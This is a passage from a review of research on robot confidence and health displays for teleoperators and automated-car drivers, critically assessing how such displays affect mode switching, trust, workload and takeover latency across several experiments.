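The slides call the comparison group for the display "Dynamic Reliability", whereas the chapter calls its comparison group "Real-Time Trust" and uses "Dynamic Reliability" for an earlier experiment. The two comparison groups are almost certainly the same 12 people. The slides list trust questions among the operators' tasks, but people in the earlier experiment answered none during their runs and instead monitored simulated gauges for carbon dioxide and temperature. The slides also cite the 2013 paper as the source of the feedback results.

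If 28 people with these ages were divided at random into groups of 12 and 16, an age gap as large as 15 years would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The two experiments evidently drew on different kinds of people, who may also have differed in other ways, such as how often they played video games.

Age matters here because of what the team reports about it. According to Yanco and colleagues, older participants preferred certain modes and left them less often, which they connect with a lower willingness to take risks. They recommend extra training for older operators, who are more likely to allocate control poorly and to perform poorly, and describe younger people as better at managing both their workload and the robot. Most of the display's apparent effects are therefore ones that the age gap could have produced on its own:

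| Outcome | Group with the display | Expected from being younger |
|---|---|---|
| Mode switches | More | More |
| Control allocation | Better | Better |
| Wrong turns, collisions and time | Lower | Lower, if younger operators perform better |
| Workload | Higher | Unclear |
| Trust | No difference | Unclear |

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose neither group has a display, and the robot takes a wrong turn at every second box on an unreliable stretch. Younger operators take over after one wrong turn, while older operators, who are slower to leave the mode they are in, take over after three. The younger group loses 20 points and the older group loses 60. The younger group also switches more, allocates control better and finishes sooner, which is the pattern the team found.

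The workload result is the hardest to explain by age. If younger people manage their workload better, the younger group should have found the task easier, but it reported a higher workload. This suggests that the display had a real effect. However, frequent switching is tiring whatever prompts it, so a group that switched more because it was younger might also report a higher workload.

In another experiment on the course, the team made the driving easier for a different set of participants and compared them with the same baseline group. These participants also allocated control better, took fewer wrong turns, hit fewer obstacles, finished sooner and rated their own performance higher. Easier driving could explain all of these results, but so could the choice of baseline group. If that group was unusually reluctant to switch modes, almost any other group would have looked good by comparison,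 including the one with the confidence display.

Statistical adjustment for age would not solve the problem. The group with the display had a mean age of 22.2 and a standard deviation of 4.0, so probably very few of them were over 30, and any adjustment would rest on a guess about how middle-aged operators would have behaved with the display. The age effect may also be less certain than it looks. If the team estimated it from participants in all its experiments together, some of the good allocation that it attributed to youth could have come from the display.

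The best evidence for the display is that operators switched modes when the robot's confidence changed. Their youth wouldn't explain that timing. However, the robot became unreliable at around the same points, so operators could have been responding to its mistakes instead of the display. Switches made after the display changed but before the robot reached the next box would be much stronger evidence, because operators would have had no mistake to respond to yet.

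A better design would give each operator the display on some runs and not on others, in random order. Each operator's age would then be the same in both conditions, and the comparison would need fewer operators. However, operators who have used the display may learn where the robot tends to fail and use that knowledge in runs without it. Randomly assigning each operator to one condition would avoid this but would require more operators.

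### Did the display change trust?

According to the team's publications, the confidence display did not increase operators' trust. Desai and colleagues describe the change in allocation as independent of trust. Yanco's slides list "no difference in trust" among the feedback results, and the chapter reports that trust did not increase even though people performed better.

The project's final report to the US National Science Foundation, reproduced on the website Grantome, states instead that status feedback "can improve trust of a robot system" but increases workload. The mention of workload suggests that the statement refers to this experiment. The final report covers several years of work in one page and gives no figures for the claim, so the paper, the chapter and the slides are better evidence. In a passage on trust, the review by Lewis and colleagues also credits the team's studies with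 confirming the contribution of "confidence feedback from the robot". A reader could easily take this to mean that the display raised trust.

The two accounts would be compatible if "improve" in the final report means that trust became better matched to the robot's reliability, without becoming higher overall. *Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013), by members of the same team, says that an operator's trust should ideally follow the robot's performance from moment to moment, to limit both too much trust and too little. A single score for a whole run can miss such a change. Suppose one operator's trust stays at 5 out of 10 throughout a run, while another's is 7 when the robot is reliable and 1 during the third of the run when it is not. Both average 5, but only the second operator's trust helps in deciding when to take over.

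The small groups also make the finding of no difference imprecise. If the display had raised average trust by half a standard deviation, a comparison of 12 people with 16 would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it. The age gap could also have hidden or reduced an effect of the display if younger and older people differed in trust.

Yanco and colleagues accept the result and suggest an explanation. The display showed that the robot's confidence had fallen, but not why. Designers often expect feedback to raise trust by giving operators a more accurate idea of how the robot works. In Yanco and colleagues' example, an operator who learned that the robot has trouble reading labels from certain angles would understand the drop and could anticipate the next one. They also point out that the display could convey mostly bad news, since it could show medium or low confidence or,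 at best, that the robot was working as intended.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because no group received reasons for the drops. A simpler explanation is that operators had no good reason to trust the robot more with the display, since the researchers scripted the same pattern of mistakes for both groups and the robot was equally reliable in each. Operators might have trusted the display and felt safer with a robot that warned them, but that is different from trusting the robot's driving.

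Based on their explanation, Yanco and colleagues advise designers to choose feedback according to the effect they want. They expect a confidence display to influence how operators allocate control only temporarily, while telling operators what usually lowers the robot's confidence could have a lasting effect on how they understand the robot. Operators could learn these causes in training, so this information need not add to their workload while they are driving.

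## Do later experiments find the same effect?

Later experiments generally find, as the 2013 one did, that people take a robot's stated confidence into account when deciding who should drive. But only one, a pilot study with eight people, compared operators with and without a live display while leaving them free to switch modes. In the largest experiment that offered a choice of modes, which had 155 participants, the robot reported its confidence before each task and did not update the report. Most of the experiments found no reliable change in trust, and their results on workload conflict.

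### Eight people and a health bar

Ramesh and colleagues ran the pilot, published in 2023, to test their green, amber and red health bar. Each participant drove a simulated Husky through a mock disaster site twice, once with the bar and once without. They could switch between waypoint driving and a joystick at any time. The sites had obstacles, uneven ground and patches of laser noise. Throughout each run, participants also judged whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes on a second screen were the same. The researchers told them to give the robot priority over this task.

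Because the same people drove with and without the bar, age can't explain the results, as it might in the hallway experiment. The researchers also varied which run came first. The averages were:

| | With the bar | Without the bar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 174.4 | 175.3 | 0.96 |
| Share of the run driven by hand | 49.1% | 39.8% | 0.00 |
| Share of the run with health below 0.7 | 61.9% | 78.0% | 0.17 |
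| Share of that unhealthy time driven by hand | 64.6% | 45.2% | 0.02 |
| Accuracy on the shapes | 90.1% | 94.6% | 0.02 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the bar had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

The main finding is that operators with the bar drove by hand for 64.6 percent of the time the robot was unhealthy, compared with 45.2 percent without the bar. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that they were selective, since they drove a healthy robot by hand only slightly more often with the bar (about 24 percent of the time) than without it (about 21 percent). With the bar, the robot was unhealthy for 61.9 percent of the run, so hand driving of an unhealthy robot took up about 40 percent of the run. That leaves about 9 percent of the run for hand driving of a healthy robot, or about 24 percent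 of the time the robot was healthy.

A useful display could produce this result, but so could a difference between the arenas. Ramesh and colleagues built two arenas and appear to have used one for all the runs with the bar and the other for all the runs without it. If the first arena had more debris that operators could see and steer around, and the second had more laser noise that they could not see, operators would have taken over more in the first arena even without the bar. Changing the order of the runs does not rule this out. The researchers would also have needed to swap which arena was used with the bar.

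The statistics are also weak. The researchers ran 13 tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the bar had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 49 percent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 13, which lowers the threshold to about 0.004, and the main finding does not meet it.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the total share of hand driving differed significantly. Its table gives a p-value of 0.00, but its text says the difference was not significant. The table can't settle the matter, because it lists the same t-score, 2.36, for every comparison, and that number is the cut-off for significance with eight people, not a test result. The disagreement matters because operators could have made a general shift towards hand driving without paying attention to the bar's colour. They might have become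 more cautious after hearing that the robot could become unhealthy.

It is also unclear what operators gained from the bar. They took the same time to finish with it as without it. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the bar reduced the overall risk of robot failure, but they inferred this from the health values and did not report how many failures or collisions occurred. The fall in unhealthy time, from 78.0 to 61.9 percent of the run, was not statistically significant. Even if the fall was real, health depends partly on speed and progress, so keeping the robot moving can raise its health value without making it any safer.

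Operators did worse on the second task with the bar. They answered about 21 shape questions per run, compared with 24 without it, and their accuracy was 4.5 percentage points lower. None of the six NASA-TLX ratings differed significantly, and their unweighted average was slightly lower with the bar (54.7 against 57.1). Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the bar gave operators one more thing to look at. The extra manual driving would explain the drop in accuracy equally well. The pilot therefore has the same ambiguity as the hallway experiment, where reading the display and switching modes could both have added to the workload.

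Most participants preferred having the bar. One said that, without it, "I had to actively use my brain to detect when the robot needed help". Another found red and green helpful but did not know what to do when the bar was amber. This complicates the main finding, because the analysis counted amber as unhealthy. An operator who left the robot in autonomous mode at a health of 0.65 may have made a reasonable choice. Three participants felt that the colours did not always match the robot's state, a problem that a scripted display avoids. If the bar turns red while the robot is driving well, operators have a reason to ignore it the next time it turns red.

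The bar was also amber or red for more than 60 percent of an average run. A warning that is on most of the time doesn't help an operator much in deciding when to act. A stricter threshold for calling the robot unhealthy would make the warning rarer, but the right threshold depends on how often the robot fails at each level of health, which the pilot study did not measure.

The pilot did not measure trust in the robot either. In its "transparency/trust questionnaire", people looked at pictures of three versions of the bar and reported how easily they could tell from each when and why to switch modes. *Robot triage and variable autonomy for Human-Robot teaming* (Ramesh, 2025), the lead researcher's doctoral thesis, describes a later interface that gives cues through more than one sense to operators in charge of several robots. It improved performance and trust without adding to workload. Those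 operators also had to decide which robot to help, so the result may not apply to operators driving a single robot.

### Forecasts before the task

A much larger experiment tested the confidence scores that software computes by simulating a task many times. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, recruited 155 people online to move a robot across a grid of 31 by 8 squares. Most of the map stayed dark until the robot got close. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure. Debris knocked the robot onto a neighbouring square, but only when the robot was driving itself. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort.

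Participants did some tasks with a confidence report and others without one. The report was a sentence above the map that rated the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, from "very bad" to "very good", which the software had calculated beforehand from 100 simulated runs. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant either accurate reports or randomly chosen ones, and either a robot that drove well or one that picked a random direction half the time instead of following its plan.

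Participants began each task with 5 bonus points. They lost 5 for failing, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each manual move, so 30 manual moves carried the same penalty as aborting. This gave them a reason to use the automatic mode when they thought it would work.

Conlon and colleagues measured control allocation by subtracting the number of moves the participant made from the number the robot made, then dividing by the total. If the robot makes 20 moves and the participant makes 10, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. Scores were significantly lower after "bad" and "very bad" reports than after "good" and "very good" ones, so participants made a larger share of the moves when the robot had little confidence.

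Participants tended to follow the reports even when they were inaccurate, and a random report contains no information about the map. If all the reports had been accurate, participants might simply have been noticing when a map was difficult. Including inaccurate reports avoids a problem with the hallway experiment, in which the robot's confidence and its reliability fell at about the same time. The result is the best evidence from these experiments that a confidence report can itself change who drives. It also means that a bad report can lead people into the wrong mode.

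Participants failed less often with accurate reports than with none. However, they also aborted more often when they had a report, so they had given up on some of the tasks that didn't fail. The effect was small. The paper gives a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship), but its test statistic and number of tasks imply about 0.15.

Trust rose only slightly with accurate reports, and the rise was not significant for trust in either the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or its reliability (p = 0.25), the two kinds the questionnaire measured. The true p-values are probably higher, because the researchers seem to have counted each questionnaire once for every task it covered. How well the robot drove mattered far more. People whose robot drove well trusted it about one standard deviation more than people whose robot drove erratically.

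Conlon and colleagues published two papers on this research, but the project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both under a single study of 155 people, so they don't independently confirm each other. The other paper, *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), mentions "increased trust" in its abstract but not that the increase was small.

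An earlier online study used the same kind of confidence score for a simpler decision. Israelsen and colleagues describe how 255 people looked at maps of the truck and the pursuing motorcycle gang and decided whether to approve or cancel each delivery. The penalty was heavy for approving a delivery that ended in capture and light for cancelling. People who saw reports of both outcome assessment and solver quality did significantly better than the other groups, and their trust was slightly higher. Israelsen and colleagues consider the small rise in trust a good sign because the deliveries were difficult, and a large rise would have suggested that merely seeing a report reassured people.

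These studies support giving operators a forecast before they choose a mode, but a forecast can go out of date. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir therefore developed an algorithm that uses the surprise index to determine when to update the forecast. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes their first test of it, on a simulated delivery.

### Confidence unrelated to accuracy

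Wolff (2022), in *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams*, studied confidence information given during the task about the robot's advice rather than its driving. Volunteers directed a robot through a ruined building built in Roblox, an online game platform, while an experimenter secretly played the robot. For each victim they found, the robot recommended one of four options (no action, a first aid kit, a medical team or an evacuation), and the volunteer made the decision. Each of the two missions had up to 20 victims. Volunteers learned in training that the robot's advice was right 70 percent of the time.

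The thesis abstract states that trust was higher with confidence information. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.34 with it and 5.20 without it in the first mission, and 5.14 and 5.09 in the second. These differences were not significant (p = 0.12). Wolff describes the study as underpowered, meaning it had too few people to detect an effect of the expected size, and notes that many volunteers rushed through the questionnaires.

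How the robot presented its confidence may have mattered more. Among people who received the robot's messages as graphics, average trust was higher with confidence information (5.55) than without it (4.80), but among those who received text, it was lower (4.82 with, 5.56 without). Wolff had not planned this comparison, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a finding.

Wolff measured reliance as the share of the robot's recommendations that a volunteer accepted. It was between 0.70 and 0.72 in every condition, and Wolff concludes that reliance was well calibrated because the robot was right 70 percent of the time. But this measure doesn't show whether volunteers accepted the correct recommendations. If the robot gives 14 correct recommendations and 6 wrong ones, a volunteer who accepts only the 14 correct ones has a reliance of 0.70, and so does a volunteer who accepts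 all 6 wrong ones and 8 correct ones.

The confidence levels were also uninformative. They averaged 70 percent over a mission, but Wolff set the level for each victim at random, so a high-confidence recommendation was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. The finding of no effect on reliance is therefore little evidence about displays that carry real information. It is also compatible with the grid experiment, in which people followed random reports, because volunteers who accepted high-confidence advice and rejected low-confidence advice could still have accepted about 70 percent overall.

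### Live feedback in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have used live feedback, but they differ from the hallway experiment in what the operator saw or could control. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Trust Dynamics Prediction Model for Teleoperated Human-Robot Interaction*, Garcia Cardenas and Tapus (2025) compared limited feedback, AI-generated spoken guidance, and the same guidance with a live view in RViz, a program that draws a robot's map, position and sensor readings. They tracked people's performance, blink rate, skin conductance and facial temperature. Adding the live view to the guidance raised trust and reduced cognitive load.

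That comparison shows what a live view of the robot's sensor data adds to spoken guidance, but it doesn't test the effect of showing an estimate of how well the robot is doing. Operators in the health bar pilot had RViz on their screens in both conditions, so the pilot tested whether a single number helps people who already have a live view. This is closer to the choice a designer of such an interface faces.

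The recent system most like the one in the hallway experiment is a flying robot arm for work on industrial pipes and valves. In *SPIRIT* (Lee, Balachandran and colleagues, 2026), the operator wears a headset that shows how much authority the operator has and how uncertain the robot is about what it sees. When uncertainty is low, the robot's and the operator's commands have equal weight. When uncertainty passes a threshold, the software gives the operator full control. The operator can also change the balance with a foot pedal.

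Lee and colleagues tested the system with 15 people and report better performance and reliability. This improvement can't be attributed to the display alone, because the system also guides the operator's hand with forces and changes the balance of control automatically. To find out what the display contributes, researchers would need to compare the full system with one that lacks only the display.

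*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) did isolate the effect of the display, in a study of 25 people using a joystick to move a robot arm. The robot predicted which object the person wanted and blended its own movements with theirs, so people couldn't switch modes while they worked. Each person tried the arm without feedback and with four kinds of feedback: one box around the robot's top prediction, boxes around all the candidates with a confidence score on each, and spoken versions of both.

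All four kinds of display made the robot's guess match the person's goal more often. None was significantly better than another, so showing the confidence scores gave no measurable advantage over showing the best guess alone. Trust increased significantly only when people sorted cluttered objects with the single box, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. When there were few objects to put on shelves, 52 percent of people preferred the boxes with scores, but only 16 percent did when the table was cluttered. One participant reported not looking at the numbers in the harder task. The scores in this study measured the robot's confidence in its guess about the person's goal, which may be less useful to an operator than its confidence in its own driving.

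Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, had 20 people supervise a real four-legged robot as it explored for ten minutes at a time. The robot gave either no alerts, alerts when it slowed down or stopped making progress, or alerts when a trained model predicted that help would be useful. Participants could set a waypoint for the robot to follow, after which it resumed exploring by itself. They also checked photographs of objects the robot had detected while they supervised it.

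The robot explored 678 square metres on average with the model's alerts, compared with 569 without any. Average workload was 39.5 with those alerts and 51.5 without. Participants said the alerts saved them from watching the robot constantly while they checked photographs. In the hallway experiment, by contrast, the display came with a higher workload. Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Jiang and colleagues gave operators alerts rather than a continuous estimate of confidence, so their results do not show that a confidence bar would also reduce workload.

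### The experiments side by side

The table covers the experiments in which people could direct a robot during a task and received information about its confidence or health, or a request for help. A dash means the experiment reported no comparison.

| Experiment | Design and sample | Indicator | Switching or reliance | Performance | Trust | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues, 2013 | Real robot; separate groups of 16 and 12 | Live confidence, scripted | More switching, better allocation | Better | No difference | Higher |
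| Conlon and colleagues, 2022 | Online grid; 155 people, with and without reports | Forecast before the task | More manual control after low-confidence reports | Fewer failures, more aborts | Slight rise, not significant | – |
| Wolff, 2022 | Simulated rescue; 66 volunteers | Confidence in each recommendation, set at random | No clear effect on accepting advice | – | Slight rise, not significant | – |
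| Ramesh and colleagues, 2023 | Simulated robot; the same 8 people with and without the bar | Live health bar | More manual control of an unhealthy robot | Same finishing time | – | Same ratings, lower accuracy on second task |
| Belsare and colleagues, 2026 | Real arm; the same 25 people in all conditions | Live guess of the person's goal, with or without confidence | No choice of mode | Guess matched the goal more often | Higher with one display in one task | – |
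| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Real robot; the same 20 people in all conditions | Alerts asking for help | No choice of mode; waypoints only | Larger area explored with model's alerts | No significant difference | Lower with model's alerts |

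## Do confidence displays make appropriate takeovers faster?

Confidence displays may make appropriate takeovers faster, but the best evidence comes from car drivers. In one driving simulator, people took control three to four seconds sooner with a live reliability display than without one, although every drop in displayed reliability was followed by a failure. None of the robot results above is a takeover latency, the time from a drop in the robot's reliability to the operator taking control. Most are counts of mode switches or total amounts of manual driving, which don't show how quickly operators reacted.

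The measure that improved in the health bar pilot can give a fast takeover and a slow one the same score. Suppose a robot is unreliable from 60 to 120 seconds into a run. One operator takes over at 65 seconds and hands control back at 95, and another takes over at 90 and hands back at 120. Their latencies are 5 and 30 seconds, but they would get the same score because both switch twice and drive by hand for half of the unreliable minute. An operator who switched every ten seconds without looking at the robot would also drive by hand for half of that minute.

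Average latency can also mislead, because it leaves out operators who never take over. Suppose that without a display, four of ten operators take over after 5 seconds and the other six never do. With a display, the first four take over after 4 seconds and the other six after 12. All ten have improved, but the average latency has risen from 5 seconds to 8.8. Reporting the share of operators who had taken over within 5, 10 and 20 seconds would avoid this problem.

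### Four parts of takeover latency

Takeover latency is the sum of four parts:

- The indicator's delay: the time from the drop in reliability to a visible change in the display.
- Noticing: the time until the operator sees or hears the change.
- Deciding: the time the operator spends judging whether to take over.
- Acting: the time it takes to reach the controls and change modes.

In the earlier gravel example, the display turned red after 4 seconds and the operator took control 2 seconds later. If the operator needed 1 second to look up from another task, 0.7 to decide and 0.3 to press the button, a loud alarm could save at most 1 second, while cutting the smoothing window from 10 seconds to 2 would save 3.2 seconds. But a shorter window would also cause more false alarms, which may make operators doubt the display and take longer to decide.

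If the software predicts trouble from a map or a simulation, a confidence display can change before the robot's driving gets worse, and the operator can take over with no latency. This is the main advantage a confidence display could have over an error message.

Researchers can use an eye tracker to time when operators notice something and a log of button presses to time when they act. The decision in between is harder to observe. In a car, the moment drivers put their hands on the wheel is a useful marker, because by then they have noticed something but may not have decided to take over.

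### Spoken warnings after a wrong turn

The closest data on robot operators come from *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2012), a reanalysis of the 2012 hallway experiment by Desai and colleagues. After each wrong turn in that experiment, operators heard a spoken message with the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty. For the three conditions in which the robot's reliability dropped, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues measured how long after the latest message operators switched modes.

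Only 39 of the 400 switches followed a warning. That share probably understates how often warnings came before takeovers, because the 400 seem to include switches back into autonomy, which an error message would not normally prompt. Operators have to alternate between the two modes, so roughly half of the switches must have been takeovers, and at most about a fifth of those followed a warning. Operators must have had other reasons for the rest, such as seeing the robot misread a barcode, and some of those takeovers may have come before any wrong turn.

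Operators who had received more warnings before switching took longer to respond to the latest one (r = 0.475). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to an alarm that keeps repeating. It could also be that slow or busy operators let more mistakes pass and so receive more warnings. If repetition does slow people down, a confidence bar that is amber or red for most of a run could do the same.

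Responses were slowest when reliability dropped early in the run, and Kaniarasu and colleagues conclude that people took longer to recognise an early drop. They also report that in the original experiment, people took twice as long to switch away from autonomy after mid-run drops as after early ones. They don't discuss this apparent contradiction or say when timing started in the original comparison.

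Both results could be true if the original analysis timed all takeovers from the drop in reliability. Here is an invented case:

| | Early drop | Mid-run drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of ten operators take over | 10 seconds after the drop, with no warning | 32 seconds after the drop |
| The tenth takes over | 70 seconds after the drop | 32 seconds after the drop |
| Average latency from the drop | 16 seconds | 32 seconds |
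| Time from the latest warning, for those who had one | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |

Average latency is twice as long for the mid-run drop as for the early drop, but responding to a warning takes four times as long for the early drop. The reanalysis would include only the tenth operator from the early condition, because the others in that condition never heard a warning.

The paper labels the slow group "Auto-B", where B is the early drop, but does not make clear whether operators were leaving or entering "Auto" mode. If they were returning to autonomy, the long times may reflect reluctance to hand control back rather than slow recognition of a drop. The reported statistics also imply only about 32 switches, divided among six combinations of direction and reliability pattern.

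These warnings also differ from a confidence display because they came after the robot had already gone the wrong way. On the hallway course, the robot took about 22 seconds to drive from one box to the next, so a display that showed lower confidence as soon as reliability dropped could warn an operator up to 22 seconds before the first mistake. That would give operators more time to respond but less reason to hurry, so their response to an error message is a poor guide to how they would use an earlier signal.

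### Drivers with a live reliability display

Cars that drive themselves part of the time pose a similar problem, and researchers have timed takeovers in them much more precisely. In a University of Toronto master's thesis, *Human Automation Coordination*, Hopkins (2019) compared a live display with a simple alert. The 36 participants, aged 25 to 30, followed another car in a simulator at about 50 miles per hour. Automation controlled speed and steering, and participants could do a word-matching task on a tablet beside the wheel.

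The display was a stack of seven bars. It fell to five bars 26 seconds before each failure, then to four at 20 seconds and three at 14. At 6 seconds it dropped to two, turned orange and beeped. The alert showed a picture of hands on a steering wheel and made the same beep, also 6 seconds before the failure. Seventeen people used the display and 19 used the alert, and everyone also drove with neither.

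Some failures were predictable. The car drifted into a turning lane at a junction, which participants had learned it might do. Others were unpredictable, with the car veering off a straight road. The table shows how much sooner people reacted than they did in their own drives without a display, and how many took over before the car went wrong:

| | Predictable failure | Unpredictable failure |
|---|---|---|
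| Hands on wheel, with the alert | 2.4 s sooner | 5.0 s sooner |
| Hands on wheel, with the live display | 3.7 s sooner | 6.3 s sooner |
| Automated steering off, with the alert | 1.5 s sooner | 1.8 s sooner |
| Automated steering off, with the live display | 3.3 s sooner | 3.9 s sooner |
| Took over before the failure, with the alert | 37% (5% without) | 41% (0% without) |
| Took over before the failure, with the live display | 94% (18% without) | 82% (0% without) |

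The live display shortened latency by about 2 seconds more than the alert did. Most of that difference seems to come from how quickly people decided to take over. With the alert, nearly everyone had their hands on the wheel before the failure (95 and 100 percent in the two cases), but most of them waited for the car to go wrong before taking over. With the live display, most people took over before the car went wrong. Hopkins found no significant difference between the displays in how soon people touched the wheel, but the estimates differ by more than a second in favour of the live display, so some of the gain may have come from noticing the problem sooner.

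Part of the difference could also come from the instructions. Hopkins told people with the live display that they could take over whenever they thought it necessary, without waiting for the display to cross the threshold. Those with the alert were told it would appear 6 seconds before trouble and that they should then take over.

With either display, drivers put their hands on the wheel about 2.5 seconds earlier when the failure was unpredictable. The displays helped less at the junction, partly because some drivers were already prepared there without them. Displays may likewise help robot operators more with problems that don't show on camera, such as laser scanner noise, than with visible ones, such as a pile of debris.

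Two earlier driving studies had similar results. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) designed the seven-bar display that Hopkins adapted. According to a summary in *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), drivers with this display took over faster than a control group, even though they spent longer looking away from the road. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers a schematic uncertain face when the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, drivers who had this symbol kept a longer time to collision, which is the number of seconds before the car would hit the obstacle. A driver can improve this safety measure by reacting sooner or by reacting better.

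### Being ready before the alert

Kunze and colleagues measured both reaction time and safety, and the two measures gave different results. In their simulator, 34 people rode for 20 minutes in an automated car on a foggy British motorway while doing a visual search task on a tablet. The study varied the fog and showed only one group an animated heartbeat on the dashboard, which sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility fell. The automation failed once, behind a stopped vehicle, and both groups got a request to take over when a collision was 7 seconds away.

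Drivers who saw the heartbeat display responded 2.09 seconds after the takeover request, and drivers without it responded after 2.36 seconds, which was not a significant difference. The minimum time to collision did differ significantly, at 2.77 seconds with the heartbeat and 1.64 seconds without it. Responding about a quarter of a second sooner probably doesn't explain an extra 1.1 seconds of safety margin. The drivers with the heartbeat were better prepared. When uncertainty rose in the 40 seconds before the request, the share of time they spent watching the road rose by about 22 percentage points, while the other group's attention hardly changed.

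This experiment measured time from the takeover request, so it missed any effect the heartbeat display had before then. It also points to an option that the two-mode robot experiments tend to hide. An operator who sees confidence fall can leave the robot in autonomous mode and watch it more closely, ready to step in. That may be the best response to a moderate drop, but a log of mode switches would not record it.

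However, drivers with the heartbeat display spent 12 percent of their time before the request looking at it. They reported significantly more effort than the other group and solved fewer search tasks, even when uncertainty was at its lowest. Some disliked having to keep checking the display for changes.

In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025) tested a warning that people don't have to check for. Sixty people went through simulated takeovers online, with or without an alert about the car's uncertainty before the takeover request. They rated the version with the early alert higher for notice time and preparedness, and found it modestly easier to switch away from what they had been doing. These ratings measure how ready people felt, which doesn't show that they reacted any faster.

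A fast response isn't always the aim. *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* (Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, 2017) cites a test track study in which drivers took an average of 2.3 seconds to respond to an urgent alert and 17 seconds to respond to a staged one. The staged alert first told drivers to prepare for manual control and included a countdown, so many presumably used the time they had. A gradual display will often produce longer response times than an alarm if they are measured from the display's first change, but this does not make it worse.

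Results from different driving studies are hard to combine for the same reason. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) review research on how long drivers need to take over in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. In the 2025 version of the review, the mean takeover time in individual studies ranges from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. Takeover time varies with the urgency of the situation, what else the driver is doing and the driver's age. Older drivers typically need longer, which is another reason to be cautious about the age gap in the hallway experiment with a confidence display.

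### Faster, but at the right times?

Almost all of these experiments test whether operators take over faster, but not whether they also take over when they don't need to. Hopkins describes the comparison between the two displays as unfair because every drop in the live display led to a failure, so a driver who took over as soon as the bars began to fall was always right. If only one drop in four had led to a failure, the same habit would have produced three needless takeovers for every useful one, and the time savings in the table would have looked much less impressive.

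Schwarz and colleagues distinguish mandatory transfers of control, where a driver who does nothing will crash, from optional ones, which the driver can skip without harm. The driving studies mostly test mandatory transfers, for which a faster takeover is nearly always better, but robot operators face many optional ones. To show that a display makes *appropriate* takeovers faster, researchers would have to include drops in confidence that are not followed by a failure, and report needless takeovers as well as latency.

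An older study of pilots comes closer to this. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 flight instructors a computer aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw continual updates of the aid's confidence, so they could judge case by case whether to follow its advice.

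The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. McGuirl and Sarter do not report how quickly the pilots acted, but a stall is a serious consequence of acting wrongly or too late, so the result suggests that these pilots made better decisions in time. The live number helped even compared with accurate general information, which the other pilots already had, like the operator in the junction example who knew only the robot's average reliability. However, the pilots were deciding whether to accept advice and had no autonomous mode to leave on.

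### A remote robot with delayed video

A robot operator's latency also includes the time it takes for the display's data and the picture to reach the operator and for the command to travel back. If each trip took half a second, hallway operators would have 6.5 of their 7.5 seconds left to act on a label, which is more than twice the average takeover time in the driving studies. A warning could still prevent most wrong turns, provided the operator was paying attention.

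Noticing a problem is probably harder for a remote operator than for a driver. Schwarz and colleagues stress that drivers who aren't looking at the road rely on feeling the car brake and steer. A remote operator feels nothing when the robot tilts or loses grip, and in a typical interface the screen is the only source of warning. A display or a sound may therefore save a robot operator more time than it saves a driver, although no experiment described here has tested this.

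Video often needs more bandwidth than a single confidence value, so the value may arrive first. The display would then turn red while the video still showed the robot driving normally. An operator who checks the video before acting could mistake a correct warning for a false one, or wait for the video to catch up and lose the extra time the warning gave them. Designers could reduce this confusion by showing how delayed the video is.

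After taking over, drivers in the experiment by Schwarz and colleagues needed another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal driving. The hallway robot would cover 1.8 to 3 metres in that time, about the distance between two boxes. Unlike a driver on a motorway, a robot operator can usually stop the robot and look around before taking over, so a hurried takeover is seldom necessary. An operator who isn't sure what is wrong can also stop the robot instead of taking over.

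Delay also changes which takeovers are appropriate, because it makes operators drive worse. In the junction example, taking over was the better choice when the robot's reliability was below 0.85. If delayed video raised the operator's error rate from 5 to 15 percent, taking over would lose an average of 20(0.15) + 2, or 5 points, and would be the better choice only when reliability was below 0.75. A display that still turned red at 0.85 would prompt fast but inappropriate takeovers whenever reliability was between 0.75 and 0.85.

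## How far does trust lag behind a change in reliability?

Trust lags behind changes in a robot's reliability, but none of the experiments described here reports the lag in seconds. People usually start to lose trust once they see a mistake, but recovery varies much more. In a 2026 study, nearly everyone was willing to bet on a robot after seeing it succeed twice, even if they had first watched it fail. In a 2024 experiment, trust in a computer aid fell while the aid improved from guessing to being right every time.

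### What a question every 25 seconds can show

In their 2013 experiment, Desai and colleagues asked operators about their trust every 25 seconds during each run as well as in a questionnaire afterward, because the questionnaire alone could miss trust that collapsed and then recovered. They plotted the answers given during the run over time and calculated the area under the trust curve (AUTC).

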